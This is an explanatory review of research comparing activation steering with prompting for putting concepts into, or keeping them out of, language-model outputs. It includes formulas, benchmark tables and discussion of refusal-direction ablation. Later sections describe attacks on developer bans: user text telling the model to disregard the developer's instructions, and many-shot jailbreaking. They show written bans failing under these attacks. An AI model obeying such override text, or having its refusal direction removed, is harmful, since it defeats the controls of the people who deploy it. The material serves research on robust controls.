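# Suppressing a Concept and Eliciting a Concept: How Steering and Prompting Compare in Each Direction

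## Putting a concept in and keeping it out: the operations and the scores

People who deploy a language model often want some control over what it brings up. Eliciting a concept or behaviour means making it appear in the output when it otherwise would not, and suppressing it means keeping it out when it otherwise would appear. The concept may be a topic, a tone, a format, or a habit such as refusing dangerous requests. Prompting and steering can both do either without retraining the model. Prompting adds written instructions to the text the model reads, while steering edits the model's internal activations as it runs. Researchers have mostly compared the two on elicitation, where prompting has usually done better. That result may not carry over to suppression, because both the arithmetic of steering and the scoring change when the goal is reversed.

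Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a day trip near San Francisco. The Golden Gate Bridge may or may not come up. The developer has four ways to intervene:

- Write a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads apart from the user's message) that calls for the bridge. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, gives the example "when answering, always mention golden gate bridge".
- Write a negative instruction, meaning an instruction not to do or mention something: "do not mention the Golden Gate Bridge".
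- Leave the text as it is and add a steering vector for the bridge to the activations.
- Subtract the same vector, or delete whatever part of the activations lies along it.

Anyone who can edit the prompt can use the two written versions. The two vector versions require access to the model's internals, so in practice only the company that trained the model can use them unless the weights are open. The written ban also has to name the bridge to forbid it, while the vector adds no words to the prompt.

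### Activations and steering vectors

A model keeps a long list of numbers for each token it reads and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a contribution from this list and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation that steering usually edits. Later layers compute their contributions from the edited activation, so the edit affects them too. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

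Such a list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports experiments on Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google whose vectors have 5,376 dimensions. Steering rests on the hypothesis that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that moving an activation along the right direction makes a concept more or less prominent in what the model writes.

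The simplest way to find a direction is difference in means. You run the model on texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, average the activations within each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Whatever the two sets have in common tends to cancel. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to harmful and harmless requests in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They note that the resulting vector's length is meaningful as well as its direction, because the length is the distance between the two averages.

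Recipes for a steering vector differ in which activations they average. *AXBENCH*, a steering benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), uses 72 examples with each concept and 72 without. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a single prompt per concept, "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, and subtracts the average activation over 100 unrelated nouns. Developers can also train a vector, adjusting its numbers until adding it makes the desired responses more likely.

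None of these recipes guarantees a vector that works. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) built its vectors from 64 pairs of passages per concept and had to drop xylophones because the xylophone vector did not make the model talk about them. A failed vector is obvious in elicitation but easier to miss in suppression, because a model that never mentions xylophones looks the same whether or not the vector works.

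### Adding, subtracting and deleting

Write h for the activation, v for the steering vector and α for the steering factor, the number that sets how hard to push. Steering by addition replaces h with

h + αv

With a positive α this elicits the concept. A negative α turns it into subtraction, or negative steering, which should suppress the concept.

Directional ablation works differently. It measures how far h extends along v and removes exactly that much:

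h − ((h·v) / ‖v‖²) v

Here h·v is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products), and ‖v‖ is the length of v. When v has length 1, the division is unnecessary. Afterwards, the component of h along v is zero, whatever it was before.

A one-sided version removes the component only if it is positive:

h − (max(0, h·v) / ‖v‖²) v

A two-dimensional example shows how these operations behave. Let v = (1, 0), so that an activation's first number is its component along the concept. At one token that component is large, h = (3, 4), and at another it is already negative, h = (−2, 4).

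| Operation | Result for (3, 4) | Result for (−2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2v | (5, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Subtract 2v | (1, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Subtract 5v | (−2, 4) | (−7, 4) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| One-sided ablation | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) |

Subtracting 2v leaves some of the concept in the first token, while subtracting 5v overshoots zero. No single factor is right for both tokens, because subtraction removes a fixed amount regardless of how much was there. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that addition in general has this problem, because the same factor can produce different behaviour on different prompts, depending on how much of the behaviour the model was already showing. Ablation has no factor, so there is none to get wrong, but it also can't be strengthened if deleting the component isn't enough, because applying it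 again at the same place changes nothing.

The same value of α can mean pushes of different sizes in different papers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the formula multiplies a vector of length 1 by the typical size of an activation at that layer, so α = 1 means a push about as large as the activation itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mostly uses α = 4 on raw vectors whose average length is 4,664. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries factors from 20 to 400 on its larger models.

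Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer, but ablate at every layer and every token position. They do this because each layer adds to the residual stream, so if the edit deleted the component only once, a later layer could add it back.

The one-sided version exists because making an activation negative is different from removing a concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues use it in training so that their vectors learn to null out a concept as well as insert it. When they test suppression, though, they use plain subtraction with negative factors.

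Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, found a related problem at the model's output. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a built-in direction for each concept, and each word in the vocabulary is positively or negatively aligned with that direction to some degree. Subtracting the concept's contribution from the word scores lowers the scores of positively aligned words, as intended, but raises those of negatively aligned words, because subtracting a negative number is adding. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, plain subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They fix this by applying the same one-sided method to the scores, lowering only those of positively aligned words. They combine this with an ordinary negative push on the activations.

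### Why zero need not mean absent

Directional ablation sets the component along v to zero, which assumes that this component is zero when the concept is absent. Marshall and colleagues argue that the assumption usually fails. Typical activations sit far from the origin, and the ordinary level of most behaviours is above zero.

Go back to h = (3, 4), and suppose that texts with no trace of the concept have an average component of 2 along v. Then only one unit of the three is unusual. Ablation gives (0, 4), two units below the level of a text that simply isn't about the concept. Subtracting v once would have been closer. Marshall and colleagues propose to delete the component and then put back the average from examples without the behaviour, which here gives (2, 4). In general the formula is

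h − (component of h along v) + (component of the reference average along v)

The correction made a practical difference on one recurrent network, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, where plain ablation of the refusal direction turned the output into strings of symbols and digits, while the corrected version produced readable text. Plain ablation did work on many other models, so setting the component along the direction to zero is sometimes adequate.

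The average is not always the safer target either. In older work on image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that fixing parts of the network at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their average over the training data. The damage probably depends on whether the chosen value is one that the rest of the network normally receives. Elicitation only has to move the activation far enough in a known direction, but suppression also needs a value to stop at, which cannot be worked out from the vector alone.

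### Scoring both directions

To compare methods, researchers need a number that rewards control over the concept without rewarding a ruined answer. The usual one comes from AxBench. A second language model acts as judge and gives each response three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score rates how well the response incorporates the concept. The instruction score rates whether the response is on the topic of the request, and the fluency score whether it reads naturally. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

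3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it also runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if any rating is 0. Unlike an ordinary average, the harmonic mean mostly keeps a high rating from making up for a very low one. In one example, Wu, Arora and colleagues prompted a model to work positive sentiments into its answers and asked it to explain natural selection. The model compared evolution to an artist chiselling a sculpture. The judge gave 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other ratings, for an overall score of 1.5.

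The ratings are separate because the judge, when asked to rate everything at once, tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. Without the fluency rating, a steered model could score well by producing unreadable fragments related to both the concept and the request.

For suppression, Wu, Yu and colleagues keep the instruction and fluency scores and replace the concept score s with 2 − s. Take average ratings of s = 0.2 for the concept, 1.6 for the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. The suppression version of the concept score is 1.8, and the overall score is

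3 / (1/1.8 + 1/1.6 + 1/1.0) ≈ 1.38

The same three ratings scored as elicitation would come to about 0.45.

Flipping the scale is simple, but it gives partial credit for some mentions of a concept, while a person who banned the concept would count any mention as a failure. The judge is told to give a 1 when the concept appears "minimally or awkwardly" and a 2 when the response integrates it well. Under 2 − s, a clumsy mention of the bridge therefore earns half marks for suppression and a graceful mention earns none.

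Damaged text also scores higher on the flipped scale. For example, a response rated 0 for the concept and 1 for both topic and fluency has an overall score of 0 for elicitation but 1.2 for suppression.

### Two different starting points

Suppose we ask the unmodified model a neutral question, such as which herbs are good for drying. Its answer is fluent and on topic and doesn't mention the bridge, so it is rated 0 for the concept and 2 for both relevance and fluency. The model scores 0 on elicitation, so any higher score is due to the method being tested. But it already has a perfect score of 2 on suppression. No method can improve on that, so even the strongest will score no higher than a xylophone vector that has no effect.

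A suppression test therefore needs requests that call for the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues make them by having a language model rewrite ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions for testing chatbots. The example in their template rewrites a question about the capital of the moon so that the answer must contain emojis. Before any suppression, a model that follows these requests scores near 2 for the concept and therefore near 0 for suppression.

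The rewriting also creates a conflict between the user and the developer. In the elicitation test, the user has no view on the bridge, and the developer's control only adds something to the answer. In the suppression test, the user asks for what the developer wants kept out, so the model cannot satisfy both. The system prompts in the comparison favour the developer. Wu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write them from a template that tells the model to avoid the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question". Obeying the developer lowers the instruction score less than it otherwise would, because the judge rates only whether the answer is on topic, and an answer about the moon can be on topic without emojis.

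So when a method does well at elicitation and badly at suppression, or the reverse, the cause may be the user's opposition rather than the change of direction. The two can be separated, because a user can also oppose elicitation. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rewrites the requests to discourage the concept while still asking the same question, and the developer's control then tries to elicit the concept anyway.

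Even with rewritten requests, equal suppression and elicitation scores do not mean equal success, because the starting score for suppression depends on how well the model obeys the user. If a small model follows the rewritten request only halfway, with a concept score of 1 and full marks on the other scores, it already has a suppression score of 1.5 before any attempt at suppression.

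## One benchmark run in both directions

Much of the evidence that prompting beats steering comes from AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues built to test many methods on the same concepts and requests. They measured only elicitation. Later in 2025, several of the same researchers trained better steering vectors and tested them on the benchmark twice, once to elicit each concept and once to suppress it. Prompting did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and the vectors came no closer to prompting in suppression than in elicitation.

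### What AxBench tests

AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists a machine-written label for each feature of Google's Gemma 2 models. Wu, Arora and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B (9 billion). Some labels describe topics, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos", while others describe something closer to punctuation, such as "end-of-comment markers in code". The researchers say that the labels lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

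For each concept, AxBench draws ten requests at random from AlpacaEval, all unrelated to the concept, and the model writes up to 128 tokens in reply to each. AxBench tests each steering method with 14 steering factors. It uses five of the requests to pick the factor with the best overall score and the other five to calculate the final score. Prompting has no factor to tune. A second language model writes an instruction for the concept, which is placed before the request.

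Here are the average overall scores, out of 2, for the main methods:

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to the activations at several layers | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small changes to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector both to detect and to elicit the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the difference between two average activations | 0.239 |
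| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of the labelled feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds a direction trained to detect the concept | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains one vector with the factor fixed at 1 | 0.026 |

Prompting beat every steering vector at all four sites, but its lead depended heavily on the model. At layer 10 of the 2B model, prompting scored 0.698 and ReFT-r1, the strongest vector, scored 0.633. The 9B model followed written instructions much better, so prompting's score rose to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at one layer and 0.401 at the other.

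A score of 0.165 is probably no better than leaving the model unmodified. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified models on AxBench and got scores between 0.15 and 0.17, presumably because a few concepts turn up in ordinary answers. Unmodified Gemma-2-9B scored 0.17, while the sparse autoencoder features scored 0.191 and 0.140 on the same model. The judges were different, so the comparison is rough, but it puts the baseline for elicitation close to zero.

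AxBench also tests how well each direction detects its concept in a text. Detection performance was a poor predictor of steering performance. The linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst at getting the concept into an answer.

### How RePS trains a vector

Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that the vectors were weak because of how researchers trained them. The usual objective, language modelling, only makes example answers that contain the concept more probable. Their alternative, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), compares two answers to the same request and trains the vector to make one more probable relative to the other.

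This requires paired answers. AxBench supplies 72 requests per concept, each with an answer that includes the concept, and the researchers added a plain answer to each request. One request is for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, with online gambling as the concept. The plain answer lists houses, while the other compares House Tyrell to chips on a roulette table.

Here x is the request, y is the plain answer, yᶜ is the answer with the concept, and |y| and |yᶜ| are the answers' lengths in tokens. Each training step has three parts.

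1. Add the vector v at one layer with a randomly drawn positive factor, and compute how probable each answer has become. The concept should now win, so the quantity to increase is

   Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p_add(yᶜ | x) − (1/|y|) log p_add(y | x)

2. Start again from the unmodified model and null the vector with one-sided ablation. The plain answer should now win, so the quantity to increase is

   Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p_null(y | x) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p_null(yᶜ | x)

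3. Adjust v to reduce the loss −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as either difference grows.

Dividing by length keeps a long answer from losing merely because it has more tokens. The weights β⁺ and β⁻ depend on what the unmodified model would have written:

β⁺ = max(log p(y | x) − log p(yᶜ | x), 1)

and β⁻ is the same with the two answers swapped. Suppose the unmodified model gives the list of houses a log-probability of −60 and the gambling version −200. Then β⁺ is 140 and β⁻ is 1. The training puts extra weight on the gambling answer because it starts out so improbable.

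An earlier method, BiPO, also trained vectors on pairs of answers in both directions. But it measured each answer's probability relative to the unmodified model, which tends to keep the steered model close to its original behaviour. This makes it poorly suited to tasks like mentioning casinos in a list of fantasy houses. RePS drops this comparison from the two differences, which is why it is called "reference-free". At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, BiPO's vectors scored 0.199 on elicitation, while the RePS vectors scored 0.756.

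Wu, Yu and colleagues also found that training runs varied much less when they randomly sampled the factor in the first step than when they kept it fixed. They sampled it for their language-modelling vectors too, and that alone accounts for much of those vectors' improvement over AxBench's supervised steering vectors, which had averaged 0.026.

At test time, elicitation works as it did in training, but suppression uses plain subtraction, which was not part of the vector's training. The negative factors are the same sizes as the positive ones.

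### The two results side by side

In the suppression test, the user's rewritten request calls for the concept, and either a system prompt or the subtracted vector has to keep it out. Here are both sets of scores, with the ratio of the RePS vector's score to the prompt's:

| Model and layer | Elicitation: prompt | Elicitation: vector | Ratio | Suppression: prompt | Suppression: vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
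| Gemma-2-2B, 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 1.08 | 1.397 | 1.205 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.83 | 1.396 | 0.929 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.83 | 1.447 | 1.100 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.58 | 1.431 | 0.834 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.83 | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-27B, 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.82 | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.82 |

The ratios on the right are lower than those on the left in four rows and about the same in the other two, whereas they should be higher if steering had a natural advantage at suppression. The vector beats prompting on elicitation only at layer 10 of the smallest model, and it does not beat prompting there on suppression. On the 27B model, the vector trails by slightly less in absolute terms on suppression (0.227) than on elicitation (0.278). In every other row the absolute gap is larger on suppression,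 though only slightly on the 12B model.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the test also changed between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The larger models had 100 concepts instead of 500 and better training data, and they could write up to 768 tokens instead of 128. Prompting gets much better at elicitation as the models grow, and somewhat worse at suppression from 9B to 27B. This may be because a larger model obeys the user's rewritten request more faithfully. But a longer answer also leaves more room for a concept to appear, which should help elicitation and hurt suppression whatever the model's size.

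The RePS objective itself did little to improve suppression on the smaller models. Vectors trained by plain language modelling, with no negative half, suppressed concepts slightly better than the RePS vectors on all four Gemma 2 rows, for example 1.154 against 1.100 at layer 20 of the 9B model. On Gemma 3, RePS was ahead by 0.12 on the 12B model and 0.09 on the 27B. The language-modelling vectors were also better at detecting concepts on Gemma 2. Perhaps a direction that tracks where a concept is present is better for removing it than one that is good at inserting it, but most of the differences in suppression are too small to draw conclusions from.

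### What would an unmodified model score?

The ratios in the table only describe the scores, because an unmodified model may already have a fairly high suppression score.

Wu, Yu and colleagues give no score for an unmodified model on the rewritten requests. They also give no result for steering at negligible strength, since the smallest factor they tried was 2 for Gemma 2 and 20 for Gemma 3. Without a baseline, we can't tell from their table how much suppression either method achieved.

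The unmodified model's missing score could change the suppression comparison a great deal. On the 27B model, the prompt scored 1.258 and the vector 1.031. The vector achieved about 70% of the prompt's improvement if the unmodified model would have scored 0.5, but only about 12% if it would have scored 1.0. The elicitation comparison is much less sensitive to this baseline. Subtracting a floor of 0.16 from both elicitation scores on the same model changes their ratio from 0.82 to 0.80.

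The true floor is probably low for the 27B model, which follows instructions to include a concept very well. The 2B model is more worrying because it scored only about 0.7 when prompted to include the concept. As noted earlier, a small model that complies only halfway can start at 1.5, which is higher than any score in the suppression half of the table. On the smallest model, both methods may therefore have done worse than no intervention, by damaging the answer more than they reduced the concept.

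Prompting still beats the vector despite this problem, because both methods were tested on the same requests and so had the same starting point. But we can't tell how large its lead is relative to the effect.

### Were the vectors built for suppression?

The comparison may still be unfair to steering, because these vectors had almost no training in removing a concept that someone had asked for. The 72 training requests are neutral. When asked about minor fantasy houses, for example, the model is already far more likely to give a plain answer than one about roulette, even before nulling. The negative half of the objective is therefore nearly satisfied from the start, and training on it changes the vector little.

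Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding training pairs in which the request calls for the concept and the preferred answer leaves it out, as in the suppression test. They dropped these pairs after comparing performance during their search for good training settings. But that search ranked settings by their elicitation score on a development set of three concepts. If they judged the added pairs by the same score, they rejected them for their effect on elicitation, and we don't know how the pairs would have affected suppression.

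The suppression test covered only single vectors. The elicitation test also included LoRA and LoReFT, which make more flexible edits at several layers and often did better than the vector. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, LoReFT trained with RePS scored 0.759 against the vector's 0.624, and at layer 20 of the 2B model it scored 0.805, ahead of prompting's 0.731. Those are the two sites where the vector did worst at suppression relative to the prompt. A more flexible edit might have narrowed that gap, though on the 12B and 27B models both LoRA and LoReFT were worse than the vector at elicitation.

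So the table supports the fairly narrow conclusion that subtracting a vector trained to insert a topic keeps that topic out less well than a prompt banning it does.

### Rules instead of topics

An appendix to the same paper reports a contrary result. Wu, Yu and colleagues wrote 20 rules about the form of an answer, such as responding with emojis, using only capital letters or including several telephone numbers. The user asked the model to follow the rule, and the developer's control was meant to prevent this. They tested the written ban both before and after the user's request.

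| Model | Ban before request | Ban after request | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.843 | 1.034 | 1.039 and 0.983 (layers 10 and 20) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.924 | 1.220 | 1.124 and 0.960 (layers 20 and 31) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.769 | 0.815 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.774 | 0.815 | 0.960 |

On every model, the steering vector suppressed the concept better than a ban placed before the request. On the two larger models, it also outperformed a ban placed after the request, by 0.29 and 0.15. The vector's advantage is larger when requests include an attack telling the model to ignore the developer, which these requests did not.

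Twenty rules are a small sample next to 500 topics, and short programs, rather than a language model, rated whether answers followed them. Some of these programs are very strict. If an answer contains a single past-tense verb, the past-tense check counts the rule as fully followed, so suppression scores zero. The check for double line breaks does the same if an answer has two paragraphs separated in the usual way. An ordinary, well-written answer fails both suppression tests, and these are among the rules on which the vector did badly.

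Steering did well on emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language. The researchers attribute this to such answers looking very different from the model's normal output, which gives the vector a clearer signal from the training pairs. In one example, the user asked in capitals for instructions on wrapping a present, to be written only in capitals. The steered Gemma-3-12B's answer still introduced a guide "using all capital letters", but the guide was in ordinary sentence case.

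Moving the ban from before the request to after it raised the score from 0.924 to 1.220 on Gemma-2-9B. The ban always came first in the test on topics, so prompting's lead there might have been larger if the ban had come after the request. Neither method seems to have been at its best in the main comparison.

### Elicitation since RePS

Newer steering methods have mostly closed the gap on elicitation, at least on some models. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports the strongest AxBench scores for a vector, using a prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV). Ordinary steering edits the activations at every token of the prompt and the answer, while PrOSV edits only those at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. This still affects the whole answer because the model stores information about each prompt token and uses it through attention as it generates the answer.

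PrOSV also learns its steering factor together with its direction, so it needs no search for a good factor afterwards. Such a search uses only five of the ten test requests, and the factor it finds is often not the best one for the other five. In a retest on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, RePS scored 0.947 with the factor chosen in the normal way. Choosing the factor on all ten requests raised this to 1.138, above prompting's 1.060. The higher score is inflated because the factor was chosen after seeing the results, but part of the vectors' deficit evidently comes from how the factor is normally chosen. The same problem presumably affects the suppression scores for RePS.

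| Model | Prompt | RePS vector | PrOSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | 1.060 | 0.947 | 1.102 |

PrOSV scores higher than prompting on the smallest and largest models and clearly lower on Gemma-2-9B. Its lead of 0.042 on Qwen is effectively a tie, because scores vary a lot from concept to concept, with standard deviations of 0.338 for PrOSV and 0.240 for prompting. Over 100 concepts, that lead is about one standard error if we treat the two sets of scores as independent.

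The researchers trained PrOSV for elicitation only, leaving out the negative half of RePS, and did not test it on suppression. They think their training scheme could be extended to suppression, but with a separate factor for each direction.

Methods that need no training have improved too, though prompting still leads. Xenos and colleagues start from a difference in means and filter out directions along which other concepts also vary, to avoid injecting an accidental topic or writing style with the concept. Their method scored 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B, against 0.48 for ordinary difference in means and 1.03 for a one-line prompt. Sparse autoencoder features scored poorly at first, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* lists a score of 0.546 on Gemma-2-9B from later work that selected the features more carefully.

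None of this newer work repeats the suppression test. Xenos and colleagues, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) all use AxBench for its original purpose, which is to test getting a concept into the answer. The RePS tables appear to be the only AxBench results that cover both directions.

### Traits and personas

AxBench is mostly about topics, and steering does better when the target is a trait. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared prompting with steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They computed each steering vector as a difference in means from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. The prompts only told the model who to be. GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

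| Kind of behaviour | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception or hallucination | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

The averages for traits and misaligned behaviour are close, but individual behaviours differ widely. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but 40 to 60 points lower on the Marie Curie and doctor identities. Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can shift a general disposition but cannot supply the facts and vocabulary that a particular identity requires. A prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model retrieve stored information about her.

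These scores don't account for whether the answer is relevant or coherent, which makes steering look better than it would on AxBench. Average relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT-4-class model from OpenAI. Coherence fell to 49.3 from about 88. For hallucination in particular, an answer may score high partly because it is incoherent and off-topic.

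Xenos and colleagues found a similar split between traits and topics under stricter quality controls, counting only settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85%. On Gemma-2-9B, their steering method beat prompting by 89.4 to 76.7 on emotions and by 82.4 to 70.4 on personality traits, but it lost on AxBench's topics. So the better method can depend on the kind of concept, even when the direction stays the same. The reversal between topics and rules in the RePS suppression tests may be another example.

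## When the user's text opposes the control

In the rules test, the user asks for a format that the developer has banned, such as an answer full of emojis, but never mentions the ban. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the same 20 rules and RePS vectors. They added text to each request in which the user insists on the format and tells the model to disregard instructions against it. On the larger models, written bans mostly failed, while steering mostly kept working.

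### Twenty rules under attack

Each cell gives the suppression score without the attack, then with it. Wu and colleagues chose the steering factors using the version without the attack, so the vectors were not tuned to resist it.

| Model | Ban before request | Ban after request | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.924 → 0.561 | 1.220 → 0.320 | 1.124 → 0.952 (layer 20), 0.960 → 0.518 (layer 31) |
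| Gemma-3-12B | 0.769 → 0.427 | 0.815 → 0.171 | 1.104 → 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.774 → 0.275 | 0.815 → 0.135 | 0.960 → 0.734 |

On the 12B and 27B models, the attack reduced the written bans' scores by between 44% and 83%, and the steering vectors' scores by less than 25%.

Without the attack, a ban placed after the request works better than one placed before it, but with the attack it works worse. The wording of the attack may explain this. In the example that Wu and colleagues publish, the user tells the model to disregard the instructions that come next, which would include a ban placed after the request.

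These scores also roughly indicate how the model would behave with no control, which the topic test did not show. On the 27B model, the ban after the request scored 0.135 under attack. Unless the ban itself lowered the score, an unmodified model would score about the same or lower, so most of the vector's 0.734 reflects a real change in the output. Some of that change may be damage, because a garbled answer can also break a formatting rule.

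The vector also becomes less effective when the user's text opposes it, even though it subtracts the same amount whatever the user writes. Presumably a more insistent request produces a larger component along the concept's direction, so subtracting a fixed amount leaves more of it behind. Text can even counteract ablation, since a system prompt can restore some refusals after researchers have deleted the refusal direction.

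Wu and colleagues describe RePS as resilient to attacks that defeat prompting, and they report that steering was more robust on all four models. On the two smaller models, that is true only at the better of the two layers. At layer 31 of the 9B model, the vector scored 0.518, below the 0.561 for a ban placed before the request. On the 2B model, the same kind of ban scored about 0.77, between the vector's 0.808 at layer 10 and 0.557 at layer 20. The attack also lowered that ban's score by only about 8%, compared with 22% and 43% for the vectors. A developer could have picked the right layer in advance, though, because layer 10 on the 2B model and layer 20 on the 9B model were also the better ones without the attack.

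The RePS objective also seems to matter more under attack. RePS vectors scored higher than vectors trained by plain language modelling at five of the six sites with the attack, but lower at five of the six without it. This is weak evidence, since most of these gaps are under 0.1 and there were only 20 rules.

### Why larger models give way

Under attack, scores for the ban placed before the request fall steadily as model size increases, from about 0.77 on the 2B model to 0.275 on the 27B. Wu and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, which also makes models more likely to follow the instruction to ignore the developer.

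This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a model that follows instructions well should also be better at following the ban. Which instruction it follows must also depend on something else. In these tests, little indicates that the developer's text has more authority than the user's. Wu and colleagues attach the system prompt directly to the user's request, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* notes that Gemma 2 does not support a separate system prompt. The model therefore reads both instructions as a single, contradictory text, in which the attack is worded more insistently than the ban.

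Companies can train models to give the system prompt priority over the user. Models trained this way might resist such attacks better as they improve, so the trend across these four models may not hold for deployed chatbots.

### Hundreds of opposing examples

Users can also oppose a ban with many-shot jailbreaking, in which the prompt contains a long series of questions and answers, and every answer does what the developer has banned. If the developer has banned hashtags, the model may read 200 answers that end in hashtags before it reaches the real question. Wu and colleagues tried this on Gemma-3-12B with up to 200 examples. They steered only the answer and the 100 tokens before it because the prompts were so long.

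As the number of examples grew, the vector did much better than a ban at the start of the prompt. A ban at the end, after the user's question, did about as well as the vector.

Length alone probably doesn't defeat the ban at the start. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* tested prompts of about 1,000 tokens, made up of worked arithmetic problems unrelated to the concept. A written instruction to include the concept scored 1.03 on Gemma-2-2B, 1.33 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.47 on Qwen2.5-32B, higher than any of the vectors. These prompts were much shorter than 200 examples, but the results suggest that a written instruction can still work despite a long stretch of neutral text.

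The model also tends to leak a ban placed at the end. In one case, the user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain in all capitals how to wrap a present. The model first acknowledged that it should avoid capitals, then described the steps in ordinary sentence case. Wu and colleagues call this behaviour common but don't report how often it happened. Leaking a formatting rule only reveals what the developer wrote, but leaking a ban on a topic would also bring up the topic. A steering vector adds no text that the model could repeat.

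It is unclear why a ban at the end did so well here when it scored only 0.171 under the direct attack on the same model. The published many-shot examples also include an instruction to disregard what follows, so that instruction can't fully explain the difference. Some of the bans in the long test came with sample answers that obeyed them, which may have helped.

### Reversing the roles

All of these tests involve keeping a concept out of the answer. If steering's advantage came from suppression itself, the advantage should disappear when the developer wants the concept in the answer and the user doesn't. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports this reverse test on 50 AxBench concepts.

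In one case, the developer wants references to night-time, while the user asks for a list of places to visit in November with daytime activities only. The user doesn't mention the developer's instructions or try to trick the model. The developer's prompts average about 93 tokens.

The table gives overall scores for elicitation, first with neutral requests and then with opposing ones. The full-sequence vector edits every token, as RePS does. The prompt-only vector is PrOSV. The scores with neutral requests come from the larger benchmark of 100 or 500 concepts, so the declines are approximate.

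| Model | Prompt | Full-sequence vector | Prompt-only vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.698 → 0.102 | 0.769 → 0.737 | 0.803 → 0.457 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 → 0.080 | 0.886 → 0.847 | 0.905 → 0.601 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 → 0.125 | 0.982 → 0.925 | 1.102 → 0.775 |

Prompting's score fell below about 0.15, the score of an unmodified Gemma model on neutral requests, so the developer's instruction had almost no effect. Scores were even lower, near zero, in preliminary runs that put the instruction after the user's request. The full-sequence vectors lost only about 5% of their score.

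Steering therefore has an advantage over prompting when the user opposes the developer. It is more robust because the user can't argue with it, which is equally useful for eliciting a concept and for suppressing one.

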